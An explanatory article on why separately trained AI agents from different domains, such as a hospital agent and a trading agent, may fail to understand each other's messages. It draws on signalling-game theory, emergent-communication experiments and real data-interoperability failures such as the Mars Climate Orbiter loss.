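# When specialised AI agents stop understanding each other: how communication protocols diverge across domains, and how to test, prevent and repair it

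## What it means for AI agents to share a language

An AI agent is an AI system that observes its surroundings, makes decisions and acts on them. Many agents also exchange messages with other agents, which requires a protocol, a set of rules for forming, sending and reading messages. Engineers sometimes write these rules, but agents can also develop them during training, in which case no written version exists. Problems can arise when agents from different domains (fields of work with their own data, goals and vocabulary) have to communicate. Interoperability is the ability of separately built agents to exchange messages and act correctly on them.

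In an invented example, a hospital agent monitors admissions and laboratory results in a large city. It detects a cluster of severe pneumonia and sends a warning. A trading agent at an investment fund receives the warning and has to decide whether to keep its airline shares, sell some or sell them all. Neither agent was trained on data from the other's field.

### Four places where the warning can fail

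*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent protocols, divides communication into three layers, which can be called delivery, format and meaning. Delivery covers whether messages arrive reliably, format whether both sides use the same message structure, and meaning whether both sides mean the same thing. A fourth layer lies underneath these, the internal representation, which is the pattern of numbers a model uses to encode an input.

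Message delivery is mostly straightforward, but duplicated warnings are easier to overlook than lost ones. Yuan and colleagues describe "at-least-once" delivery as the default guarantee, which means that the same message can arrive twice. If a warning arrives twice, a trading agent that sells 1,000 airline shares per warning will sell 2,000 unless something in the system discards duplicates.

Even if the warning arrives once and intact, the receiver can misread its format. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and purchasing, production and logistics agents then rely on the wrong number. An agent could misread a count of infections in the same way. Engineers guard against such errors with a schema, a machine-checkable description of what a message must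 contain, but 105,000 is a valid number, so it would normally pass the check.

The COVID-19 outbreak provides a real case for the meaning layer. On 12 February 2020 the Chinese province of Hubei reported a record 14,840 new confirmed cases. According to Xinhua's *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19* (2020), 13,332 of them were clinically diagnosed. Hubei had just begun to count patients with symptoms but no positive laboratory test as "confirmed". Without them, the total was 1,508. The University of Hong Kong's School of Public Health cautioned that the jump may not have reflected any significant change in the outbreak, since some of the added patients had fallen ill days or weeks before. A week later China's National Health Commission reversed the change in definition.

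Business Insider reported that global stocks fell the day after the record count. The news reports explained the change, so it is hard to say whether investors misread the figure or understood it and disliked it anyway. A trading agent that received only a field labelled "new confirmed cases" would not have had that explanation. The number would have been true and correctly delivered and formatted, but comparing it with the previous day's would have misled the agent.

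The two agents could often fix this with a dictionary, for instance by agreeing that "confirmed" means a positive laboratory test. But the trading model may still lack a distinction on which the hospital's warning depends. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, points out that people and machines each reason with a compressed map rather than over every possible state of the world. The map groups situations together and keeps only some of the differences. A hospital model might separate infections that spread before symptoms appear from those that spread only afterwards, since that decides whether isolating the sick will work. A model that learned from prices might group both as roughly "health scare, airlines fall, airlines recover". The warning could then state the difference in agreed words and still not change what the trading agent does.

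Brunnermeier sets a fairly mild condition for shared understanding. Each party must be able to translate the other's categories well enough to interpret and evaluate them, but their maps need not match. The paper is about people dealing with AI systems in finance, and it describes its own policy conclusions as speculative. Applying the condition to two AI agents goes beyond what the paper covers.

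### The Lewis signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis worked out in 1969 how signals could acquire meaning among parties who have no earlier language in which to agree on one. Lewis's device was a small game, and most research on how artificial agents develop codes still uses some descendant of it. With three states, three signals and three acts, and the hospital and trading agents as players, one round goes like this:

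1. Chance picks a state: no outbreak, a contained outbreak or a spreading outbreak.
2. The sender (the hospital agent) sees the state and sends one of three signals, A, B or C. The signals have no meaning at the start.
3. The receiver (the trading agent) sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act: keep the shares, sell some or sell all.
4. If the act fits the state, both players earn 1. Otherwise both earn 0.

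The players always earn the same amount, so neither has a reason to deceive. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, gives the exact form. A sender strategy *s* assigns a signal to every state, a receiver strategy *r* assigns an act to every signal, and the expected payoff to each player is

$$u(s,r)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\pi(\sigma_j)\;u^*\big(\sigma_j,\;r(s(\sigma_j))\big)$$

where π(σ<sub>j</sub>) is the probability of state *j*, and *u*\* equals 1 when the act fits the state and 0 when it does not. If the states are equally likely, this is just the share of states in which the receiver ends up doing the right thing. Lewis's term for a pair of strategies that scores a full 1 is a signalling system. Here are three of them.

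| State | Fitting act | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outbreak | Keep shares | A | B | A |
| Contained outbreak | Sell some | B | C | C |
| Spreading outbreak | Sell all | C | A | B |

There are six in all (3 × 2 × 1 ways to assign three signals), and each earns the maximum payoff. The sender's rule maps states to signals, and the receiver's maps signals to acts. As *Communication and Representation* (2020) explains, the two rules together map states to acts, and the payoff depends only on the state and the act. The formula therefore doesn't favour A over B as the signal for "no outbreak".

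Once a pair has a code, though, neither player can gain by changing it alone. A signalling system therefore fits Lewis's account of a convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is the standard example. It would work as well if everyone drove on the left, but a driver who switched alone would be worse off.

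If the hospital agent has learned Code 1 with its colleagues and the trading agent has learned Code 2 with its own, the trading agent will respond wrongly to every message, even though each agent communicates perfectly with its own colleagues. When there is no outbreak, the hospital agent sends A, which the trading agent reads as a spreading outbreak, so it sells everything. When an outbreak is contained, the hospital agent sends B, and the trading agent keeps its shares. When an outbreak is spreading, the hospital agent sends C, and the trading agent sells some. If the trading agent had learned Code 3 instead, it would respond correctly in one of the three states. Averaged over the five codes that differ from the hospital agent's, the success rate is one in five, which is worse than the one in three the trading agent would get by ignoring the messages and guessing.

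This sort of failure is easy to repair once somebody notices it, because Codes 1, 2 and 3 make the same distinctions with different labels. A three-line dictionary can translate any of them into any other.

Other codes are harder to convert. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms describes partial pooling, where the sender uses one signal for two of three equally likely states and the pair succeeds in two rounds out of three. Players can get stuck in this pattern, as they did in 4.7% of runs in one set of evolutionary simulations, although a little random mutation seems to be enough to get them out. Suppose the hospital's community uses one signal for both "no outbreak" and "contained outbreak", while the traders use one signal for both "contained" and "spreading". No dictionary can convert the hospital's code into the traders', because each code makes a distinction that the other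 lacks. The same problem occurs at the layer of internal representation when the distinction is missing from the model itself as well as from its messages.

Skyrms has another result that matters for outbreak warnings in particular, because outbreaks are rare. Take two states, one of which occurs 90% of the time. A receiver that ignores every signal and always performs the act for the common state earns 0.9 on average. So a log in which the trading agent responded correctly on nine days out of ten is compatible with no communication at all. (Skyrms adds that a large enough payoff in the rare state can offset this, as with animals and predators. It may not pay to disregard the alarm even if it hardly ever sounds.)

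Agents can also coordinate successfully while interpreting signals differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) puts the sender and receiver in separate environments, where the sender never learns which act the receiver performed, and measures both how often the agents coordinate and how similarly they interpret the signals. These two measures are hard to separate in Lewis's version of the game. A hospital and a trading desk seem more like the paper's separate environments than like Lewis's game.

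### The referential game

*Drawing with Strangers* (2026) calls the referential game "a modern instantiation of the Lewis signaling game". A sender describes a target, and a receiver must pick it out from several candidates. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes an influential version from 2017, in which both players are neural networks. The sender gets two photographs, for instance of a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and sends a single symbol from a fixed alphabet. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order. If it picks the target, both networks earn a reward. Over many rounds, training adjusts their weights to earn more reward, without anyone specifying what each symbol should stand for.

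In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language models play this game with eight objects that differ in colour, shape and size. The receiver sees four of them in each round, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. After each of the 200 rounds, both agents learn what the target was and whether the receiver chose correctly. The researchers compute their language measures over the last 50 rounds, when the code has had time to settle.

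Lewis's receiver needs a separate act for every state, but in the referential game the message only has to separate the target from the other candidates on display, which can take much less than a word for the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni showed this in a 2018 experiment, recounted by Lazaridou and Baroni. They trained two networks on photographs of about 500 kinds of object, then tested them on blobs of random noise. The networks communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs, so their symbols did not mean "dog" or "car". The networks were probably comparing shallow visual properties of the two images. A high score in a referential game is therefore good evidence that a pair has a working code, but weak evidence about what the code refers to, which an outsider needs to know in order to use it.

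### Designed protocols, learned codes and ordinary language

In a designed protocol, people set the rules before the agents meet. Older protocols for software agents, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, also tried to define what messages meant, using formal message types tied to an ontology, an agreed list of concepts, definitions and relations. Yuan and colleagues judge that this made them rigid and hard to scale. Current protocols mostly specify how messages are delivered and formatted, and leave meaning to the agents. For example, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol to connect language models to outside tools. A service using it can publish a function named book_flight and specify its inputs exactly, but the service and the agent calling it may still differ over what booking a flight involves. Even *Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed architecture whose top layer is called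 "semantic interoperability", standardises syntax in that layer and leaves deeper agreement on meaning as an open research problem.

Agents develop a learned code during training, as in the games above, without anyone designing it. Researchers call this process emergent communication. The code may consist of discrete symbols or continuous vectors of numbers. Lazaridou and Baroni note that two agents exchanging vectors in effect become a single larger network. A learned code fits its task closely, but it is undocumented, so people can only work out what it means from how the agents behave.

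*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) observes that agents built on large language models mostly communicate in ordinary language. This has a large advantage over A, B and C, because two such agents share a vocabulary before they exchange anything. But the shared vocabulary can hide a difference in meaning that a code made of arbitrary symbols would expose at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques* illustrates this with an invented power cut. An agent that manages the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but too fragile for a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to resume normal use. Demand surges and the substation fails again. If the grid agent had sent an unknown symbol instead, the announcement agent would have had no ready interpretation to act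 on.

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off between small and broad languages. A small language makes it possible to fix the meaning of each term, as military signalling does. A broad one lets agents explain a concept or work around a missing word, but doesn't guarantee that the explanation will succeed. Agents that talk only to each other may also gradually adapt ordinary language into something closer to a learned code.

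### The conjecture

The conjecture is that agents optimised for prediction in one domain may become unintelligible to agents from another. For example, a hospital agent and a trading agent could each communicate well with agents from their own field but badly with each other, even though every message arrives and is well formed.

Agents can fail to share a language in a mild or a severe way. In the mild case, they draw the same distinctions but label them differently, like the users of Codes 1 and 2, and a translator can fix the mismatch. In the severe case, one agent has lost a distinction through optimisation that the other's messages rely on. Translation alone cannot restore it, so someone has to retrain the agent or build the distinction in some other way.

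In theory, two languages can each describe the world faithfully even though their terms don't match one for one. Barrett (2014), in *On the Coevolution of Theory and Language*, finds this between successive languages in variants of Lewis's game where the agents' predictions and language develop together. However, the models are very simple, and the result concerns one language replacing another over time.

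The closest thing to a direct demonstration with language models is a driving experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together, the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised models. Specialisation made failure much more common, but the conventions governed steering rather than messages, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The experiment also used a situation in which agents may not be able to declare a convention beforehand. The report predicts that better communication between models will make many such failures rarer.

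Some researchers expect the opposite of the conjecture. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that language models can serve as universal adapters, which work out at runtime how one service's data correspond to another's and write the connecting code. If that holds for meaning as well as for data fields, the mild version of the problem becomes a minor engineering task. Adapters would help less with the severe version, since they can only map a distinction onto something the receiving agent already represents.

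How well specialised agents understand each other depends heavily on how much common ground they keep. Agents that start from the same language model and receive a little extra training in medicine or finance may keep nearly all of it. Agents trained only on patient records or price series lack that shared starting point. The conjecture would be in doubt if hospital and trading agents that had never interacted did about as well with each other as with partners from their own field, on warnings where the right action depends on a distinction that only one of the two fields normally uses.

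## Find the cause: how separately trained agents come to use different codes

Agents trained separately can end up with incompatible codes for four reasons. Several codes may work equally well, so each group settles on one by chance. An agent may fit its code to a single partner. Two groups may have too little contact for their codes to merge. Or their tasks may reward different categories, so their messages leave out different facts. Anyone connecting a hospital agent to a trading agent needs to know which cause applies, because different causes need different repairs.

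Most of the evidence comes from small neural networks that start with no language. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) surveys about ten years of this research and warns that its small models and simple environments may limit how widely its conclusions apply. The experiments are good evidence that each cause can lead agents to use different codes, but much weaker evidence of how often this will happen between large language models.

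### Arbitrary choice among equally good codes

Suppose that the hospital agents and the trading agents sort outbreaks into the same four categories: none, contained, spreading and ending. Each group has the same four signals and attaches them to the categories at random. Whatever code the hospital has, the traders' code can relate to it in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. In nine of these 24 pairings the groups agree on no category at all, in eight they agree on one, in six on two, and in a single pairing on all four. (They can't agree on exactly three, since the last signal then has only one place left to go.) The average is

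$$\frac{8\times 1+6\times 2+1\times 4}{24}=1$$

category out of four. If the categories are equally common, a trading agent that reads the hospital's signals as if they were its own will be right a quarter of the time on average, which is what it would get by guessing.

Two codes chosen at random match on one category on average, however many categories there are, so messages from an unfamiliar agent should not help on average, and in many pairings they should do harm. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) found almost exactly this. The paper is mainly about machine consciousness, but its control experiments isolate the effect of arbitrary choice. Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of agents on the same task with the same design and varied only the random starting point. Each agent had a private state with three possible values and had to tell its partner which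 one it was in. Messages from a trained partner raised an agent's accuracy about the partner's state from 33% to 91%. No two pairs developed the same code. When agents from different pairs were mixed, in 90 combinations, the average gain from communication was 0.001, and in 51 of the 90 the messages made performance worse. The combinations that benefited tended to be ones whose codes happened to line up.

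To write the dictionary that repairs this, someone has to observe a few cases where both the signal and the true situation are known. Seeing three of the four categories is enough, because the fourth follows by elimination. This takes a little over four cases on average if the categories are equally common, but much longer if one is rare, as a spreading outbreak usually is. Mislabelling also produces consistent errors that are recognisable in a log. For example, the trading agent responds to every "contained" warning in the same wrong way.

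One might expect larger groups to be less arbitrary than pairs, but they aren't. In 2006 Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, analysed a model known as the Naming Game, in which a population agrees on a name for an object without a leader. Every agent starts with an empty list of words. In each game two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer:

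1. The speaker picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the hearer's list contains that word, the game succeeds, and both agents delete all their other words.
3. If the hearer's list lacks the word, the game fails, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

In a population of 1,000 agents, the number of competing words rises to about 500 and then falls to one. The model always ends with a single word because, from any state, there is some chance, however small, that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time, leaving everyone with only that word. Given enough games, this or some other route to agreement will occur. In simulations, the number of games needed grows roughly as the population size to the power of 1.5. Since each game involves two agents, a population 100 times larger needs about ten times as many games per agent.

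The rules don't favour any word over another, and there are so many possible words that two agents practically never invent the same one. Baronchelli and colleagues followed one population at a time, but it follows that two isolated populations will each reach perfect internal agreement on different words.

### Adaptation to one partner

Two agents can succeed together without sharing a language with each other. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, trained communities of two to ten neural networks. In each game, two agents saw different parts of a picture of a coloured shape, exchanged binary messages, and each chose one of ten captions. They succeeded only if both chose the right caption.

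In the community of two, the partners did well with each other, but when an agent played with a copy of itself, success fell to 10%, the level of chance. Each agent had developed its own way of speaking, an idiolect, that only its partner had learned to understand. In communities of three or more, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with others. Graesser and colleagues concluded that a common language emerges if and only if there are more than two users.

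(Their terminology can mislead a modern reader. They use "cross-play" for games between trained partners. The word now usually means pairing agents that did *not* train together, to see whether they understand each other.)

Later work has narrowed the claim about three agents. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of ten agents on photographs of faces, with 100 symbols available. In one version, every agent took turns speaking and listening, and listeners also learned to imitate the speakers they heard. In the other, five agents only spoke and five only listened. Training continued until both populations succeeded in 95% of games. Conventionality, the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene, was then 74% in the population that switched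 roles and 16% in the one that didn't.

The listeners with fixed roles had learned each speaker's private code. This worked, but it took about 20 million interactions instead of 500,000. In a separate comparison, adding imitation to the fixed-role population raised conventionality only from 14% to 19%. So a group of ten can have the same problem as Graesser's pairs. The important factor seems to be that an agent must later speak the code it hears.

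Many practical systems probably resemble the fixed-role version. In a hypothetical hospital, five monitoring agents only send alerts and five ward agents only receive them. These agents could communicate very well with each other, but a trading agent would still have to learn five codes to read the alerts. The sign of this problem is that success depends on which agent is sending, even inside the group.

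Designers also can't simply train agents not to adapt to each other. *Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the training objective into an information part, which measures whether messages identify what the speaker saw, and a co-adaptation part, which measures how well speaker and listener fit each other. In standard settings, the co-adaptation part kept improving on training examples while it got worse on new ones. Yet giving it less weight in the speaker's training produced a language that generalised less well. The experiment tested new inputs, not new partners, so it is only indirect evidence on this problem.

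The effect of group size is less settled. In *Emergent Communication under Varying Group Sizes and Connectivities* (2021), Kim and Oh let some agents see only colours and others only shapes, so that they had to combine their knowledge to find an object. As the groups grew into the hundreds, agents of the same kind described the same object less and less similarly, while their success rate held steady. Toquebiau and colleagues saw no such decline, with conventionality staying between 91% and 92% for 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. The results probably differ because Kim and Oh's colour agents talked only to shape agents, so two colour agents never had to understand each other. On the separate question of whether larger populations help agents communicate with outsiders, *Drawing with Strangers* reaches a more positive conclusion than *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*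 (2022).

### Limited contact between groups

Even agents that switch roles and partners may meet only part of the population. The clearest evidence on this comes from an experiment with people, Centola and Baronchelli's *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015). It repeatedly paired volunteers recruited online and asked them to name a pictured face. Two players who typed the same name earned 50 cents each, and a mismatch cost them 25 cents each. Players saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how many people were playing. The researchers varied who could meet whom. In one arrangement each person could meet four neighbours in a ring-like network, in another four contacts placed at random, and in a third anyone.

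When players had four fixed contacts, of either sort, they were still using different names at the end. On average, a third of them used the most popular one. In the fully mixed groups of 24, everyone used the same name by rounds 20 to 22, and a mixed group of 96 took about as long to agree.

Early on, however, some of the neighbour networks reached 50% success by round 4, while the mixed groups started lower because nobody kept meeting the same partners. Quick local success let small clusters entrench their own names, so a high success rate early in training does not reliably predict that a code will spread. The trials lasted only about 30 rounds, so they show that sparse contact delays agreement, but not that it prevents agreement permanently. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026), an essay that reuses the title of the 2006 paper, adds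 that populations of language models also form shared conventions.

Neural networks behave similarly. When Kim and Oh let agents communicate only with those nearby, local dialects appeared. When they widened the range, even agents that had never met could understand each other. They also compared ways of arranging a small number of links. With 16 agents of each kind and three outgoing links per agent, the success rates were as follows.

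| Arrangement of links | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No communication | 0.236 |
| All links go to the same three agents in each group | 0.384 |
| Links to neighbours only | 0.454 |
| Random links | 0.578 |
| Links chosen by an optimisation algorithm | 0.894 |
| Every possible link (16 per agent) | 0.950 |

The optimised network used less than a fifth of the possible links and lost only about 6% of the success rate. Each group had one hub that received messages from more than 12 other agents, while most agents received messages from one to four. So where the links are placed can matter more than how many there are.

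Graesser and colleagues had earlier studied what happens when two established communities meet. They trained two groups of ten agents separately, then connected some of their members and continued training. After 200,000 games per agent, success between members of different groups was 42% with 10% of the possible cross-group links in place, 51% with 15%, and about 66% with 20%. Adding more links made almost no further difference. Success also depended on how often the groups played each other. With 20% of the links in place, success between agents that had never met was 65.6% when cross-group games were twice as common as games within a group, and 52.4% when they were half as common.

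The merged language depended on the relative sizes of the groups. When one group was clearly larger, its code replaced the smaller group's. When the groups were about equal in size, a new code emerged that resembled both originals but was simpler than either, with fewer ways of expressing the same thing. This is much like a creole, a language that develops from contact between other languages.

In a chain of five communities, each in contact only with the next, neighbours understood each other almost as well as members of one community did. The communities at the two ends performed near chance when communicating with each other. Doubling the size of the middle community helped the central three understand each other but made the two ends even less intelligible to each other. The dialects disappeared when all five communities were connected directly.

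This pattern is easy to miss. A hospital agent might report to a public-health agent, which reports to an insurer's agent, which reports to a trading agent. Every neighbouring pair could pass its tests, but if someone later connected the hospital agent directly to the trading agent, the trading agent might not understand its messages at all. The sign of limited contact is that understanding declines as the number of steps between two agents grows.

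### Categories shaped by the task

When tasks reward different categories, the mismatch can be of the severe kind, which translation alone cannot repair.

Suppose three independent yes/no facts describe an outbreak: whether the disease is severe, whether it is contagious, and whether it disrupts supplies. Each is as likely to be true as false, which gives eight equally likely situations. The hospital's code has four signals, one for each combination of severity and contagion, because those two facts determine how doctors treat and isolate patients. The trading agent only needs to know whether the disease will disrupt supplies.

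Each hospital signal covers two situations, one with disruption and one without. After any signal, the trading agent is as uncertain about supplies as it was before. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If *M* is the message and *D* is disruption, the information that the message carries about disruption is

$$I(M;D)=H(D)-H(D\mid M)=1-1=0 \text{ bits}$$

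where *H*(*D*) is the uncertainty before the message and *H*(*D* | *M*) the uncertainty after it. A dictionary replaces each signal with another, and no such replacement can increase the information in the message. The trading agent will be right half the time, whatever dictionary it uses. The only cure is for the sender to say more. One extra yes/no signal is enough, provided that the hospital agent can observe the supply situation in the first place.

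Real facts are rarely independent. Suppose instead that 80% of outbreaks that are both severe and contagious disrupt supplies, against 20% of all others. The old code now carries about 0.21 bits of information about disruption. With a good dictionary, the trading agent will be right 80% of the time, up from 65% if it always assumed no disruption, but no dictionary can raise that above 80%. Because the dictionary appears to work, engineers may spend their time refining it when the remaining errors come from the message.

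A hospital agent may leave out a fact that it can see because the receiver it trained with did not need that fact. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that suggests this explanation. The researchers gave a sender an eight-digit binary number and showed the receiver the last *k* digits. The receiver had to reproduce the whole number, so the message had to carry at least the 8 − *k* bits that the receiver lacked. It could have carried all eight, but in successful runs it stayed close to the minimum. When the researchers hid more digits from the receiver, the sender's code carried more information, although the sender saw all eight digits in every version.

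A second game gave the same result with pictures of two handwritten digits. The receiver had to sort the pictures into anywhere from 2 to 100 classes, and the messages carried little information beyond the class. By analogy, training an agent only with clinicians' agents gives it no incentive to mention supplies, even if it has the data.

In one exception, the sender's messages still varied with the input even though the receiver could already see the entire number. Performance didn't change when the researchers shuffled the messages, so the receiver had been ignoring them. Message logs alone therefore can't show whether a receiver uses the information in the messages.

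More recent evidence supports a tendency rather than a law. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.57 between message entropy and task success across many learned languages, but it found no strict minimisation of entropy and left the question open. Guo and Ren (2020), in *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication*, found that the task agents learn on also affects how well their language transfers to another task. They compared languages from games in which the receiver picks out an object with those from games in which it reconstructs the object.

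Learned categories may also fail to match any human word. In the face experiment of Toquebiau and colleagues, one symbol went with smiling, youth and blond hair together, and another with being male, grey-haired and not young. Two such codes could partly overlap, so a dictionary between them would be roughly right for most messages and badly wrong for a few. When a category is missing or blurred rather than mislabelled, the log shows the trading agent responding to the same signal correctly in some cases and wrongly in others, and no consistent correction improves its responses.

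Some evidence suggests that separate groups' categories may not diverge. *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola) notes that large, independent human societies often arrive at very similar categories, and reports experiments in which separate populations converged as they grew. If that holds for artificial agents, two large hospital networks might develop much the same categories without any contact. The finding is less reassuring for a hospital and a trading desk, because they would be sorting the same outbreak for different purposes.

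## Decide what trading and medical agents must tell each other, and what errors cost

Anyone connecting two agents should first work out what the receiver needs to know. A hospital agent has far more information than a purchasing or trading agent can use, and it may still leave out the one fact the receiver's decision depends on.

Suppose the hospital agent from the earlier invented example sends the same warning about its pneumonia cluster to the trading agent, an agent that buys the hospital's drugs, and an agent that works for a health insurer. The warning reads, "Exposure high. Positive results rising. Antibiotics at risk." The hospital agent uses "exposure" for contact with an infected person and "positive" for a test that found the infection. To a trader, exposure is the money at stake in a position, and positive results are good company earnings. An insurer may use "exposure" for the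 number of people it covers and "a risk" for a single customer. A purchasing department may use "exposure" for its dependence on one supplier.

A current language model would probably work most of this out from context. A trading model that receives only labelled fields has less context, and often neither model can infer a missing unit, date or margin of error from the context it has.

### Working backwards from the decision

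The requirement for a link can be a short list for each receiver, starting with the decision the receiver has to make. The example lists below for the three agents are also invented.

| | Purchasing agent | Insurance agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | How much antibiotic to order | How much money to reserve for claims | Keep, sell some or sell all airline shares |
| Facts | Stock, daily use, delivery time | Admissions among its customers, cost per stay | Whether the disease spreads before symptoms appear |
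| Units | Vials of a stated strength | Patients and dollars | New cases per day, with the definition of a case |
| Time frame | Next 14 days | Current quarter | Since the last public report |
| Uncertainty | Earliest and latest day the stock could run out | Low and high estimates of claims | Probability that the outbreak is spreading |
| Authority | May order up to a fixed amount alone | An actuary approves any change | May alert a person, but not trade |

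A fact belongs on the list if changing it would change the agent's decision. Suppose the hospital has 600 vials of the antibiotic and normally uses 50 a day, so its stock will last 12 days. Delivery takes 10 days, so the purchasing agent can wait a day or two before ordering. If the outbreak doubles daily use to 100, the stock will last only 6 days, and the hospital will run out before a delivery arrives even if the agent orders at once. Daily use and delivery time therefore belong on the list. The species of bacterium matters to this agent only if it changes which antibiotic the doctors use.

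The unit matters because a purchasing agent that counts in boxes of ten will read "600" as 6,000 vials, or 60 days of supply at the higher rate, and order nothing.

Authority covers who vouches for a fact and what the receiver may do because of it. For the Hubei case count, it would have required a named source and a dated definition of "confirmed". The hospital may also have no right to send the trading agent the warning, because patient records are confidential and trading on information that the public doesn't have can be illegal.

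A sender can also help the receiver by saying how its plans would change if conditions did. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, had language-model agents attach such a statement to each decision, for example that they would order 15 more units if demand rose by 10%. They tested this in a simulated supply chain, from retailer back to manufacturer, in which customer demand suddenly doubled. Agents that shared only their orders and reasons over-reacted and under-reacted for more than 10 rounds, at a total cost of $7,300. With the added statements, the chain settled within three or four rounds, and the total cost was $4,251. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude 3 Haiku, which is now old, and the researchers ran only three to five trials per configuration, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents from different fields. But a drug shortage is also a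 supply-chain problem, and the hospital agent could easily add that antibiotic use will halve if admissions do.

### Visible and silent failures

When an error makes the receiver reject a message, the failure is visible and somebody usually fixes it. In a silent failure, the receiver accepts the message but misreads it, or the message disappears without any notification.

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 involved both kinds of failure, which NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes in sequence. On the way to Mars, the spacecraft repeatedly fired its thrusters, and each firing slightly changed its course. Ground software recorded the size of each push in a file that the navigators were supposed to use to calculate the trajectory. For the first four months, the file had so many format errors that the navigators couldn't use it, so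 they made their own estimates while engineers fixed the format.

The corrected file was well formed, but its numbers were in pound-seconds. The written interface specification required newton-seconds, and the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds, so it underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. Within a week the navigators could see a discrepancy, but they discussed it by email rather than reporting it through the formal system, and nobody resolved it. They had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point. The later estimate was 57 km, below the minimum survivable altitude of about 80 km. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, the orbiter cost $125 million.

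The visible errors kept the file out of use for four months, which made the silent unit error harder to find. A second source for the same fact might have exposed it. The spacecraft's software used the correct units and sent its own figures to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn of them until long after launch. NASA concluded that an early comparison with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem.

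Whether a unit error goes unnoticed depends partly on its size. *Digital Health and the State of Interoperable Electronic Health Records* gives normal blood sugar as below 7.8 millimoles per litre in Britain and 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre in the United States. A program that expects American units could easily reject a British reading of 6 as implausible. The thruster figures were wrong by a smaller factor and had no such obvious range of plausible values.

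Clinical codes are harder to check this way, because a wrong code can still be valid. LOINC, a widely used system of codes for laboratory tests, defines each code by six attributes, including the substance measured and the type of sample. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* notes that a laboratory record rarely holds all this information in one place. Software given only the word "glucose" could pick the code for a blood test when the sample was urine.

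*Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), describes a much larger problem with drug codes. The VA had started to replace its patient-record system at a few sites. When a site on the new system prescribed a drug, its software sent the drug's identification number to a shared database. Sites on the old system used that number to check whether another prescription would be safe to take with that drug. A coding error attached wrong numbers to prescriptions that went through the VA's mail-order pharmacy, so the safety checks ran on the wrong drugs.

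The errors began in October 2020, but staff didn't notice them until March 2023. A patch that April corrected new prescriptions but not the stored ones, which left wrong data for about 120,000 patients. About 67,000 of them had also received care and prescriptions at sites on the old system, and the VA didn't know whether any had been harmed. The original tests had checked that data reached the database, but not that the data were accurate when the old sites used them. Anyone testing a link between agents could easily make the same mistake.

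The same record system also sent clinical orders with incomplete routing information to an "unknown queue" without alerting the clinician. Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022) reports that about 11,000 orders went there in roughly the first eight months. One was for follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. VA OIG's *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) reports that nobody scheduled the care, and that the patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was hospitalised.

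Even a simple format limit can cause data loss without warning. In the autumn of 2020, English health authorities lost COVID-19 cases from a spreadsheet that had reached its maximum number of rows, which delayed contact tracing. By chance, some areas lost many more cases than others. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* uses this difference to estimate the effects, and associates the error with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 deaths.

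These failures involved no AI agents, so they are only analogies. They show that a link can pass well-formed messages for months or years while the receiver acts on wrong information. We can't infer from them how often language models would make similar mistakes, or whether a capable model in the navigators' place would have asked about the units.

### What a misreading costs

The average cost of misreadings is their frequency multiplied by the loss from each one. All the figures in this part are invented. If the trading agent misreads 2% of warnings and loses $200,000 each time, misreadings cost

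$$0.02 \times \$200{,}000 = \$4{,}000$$

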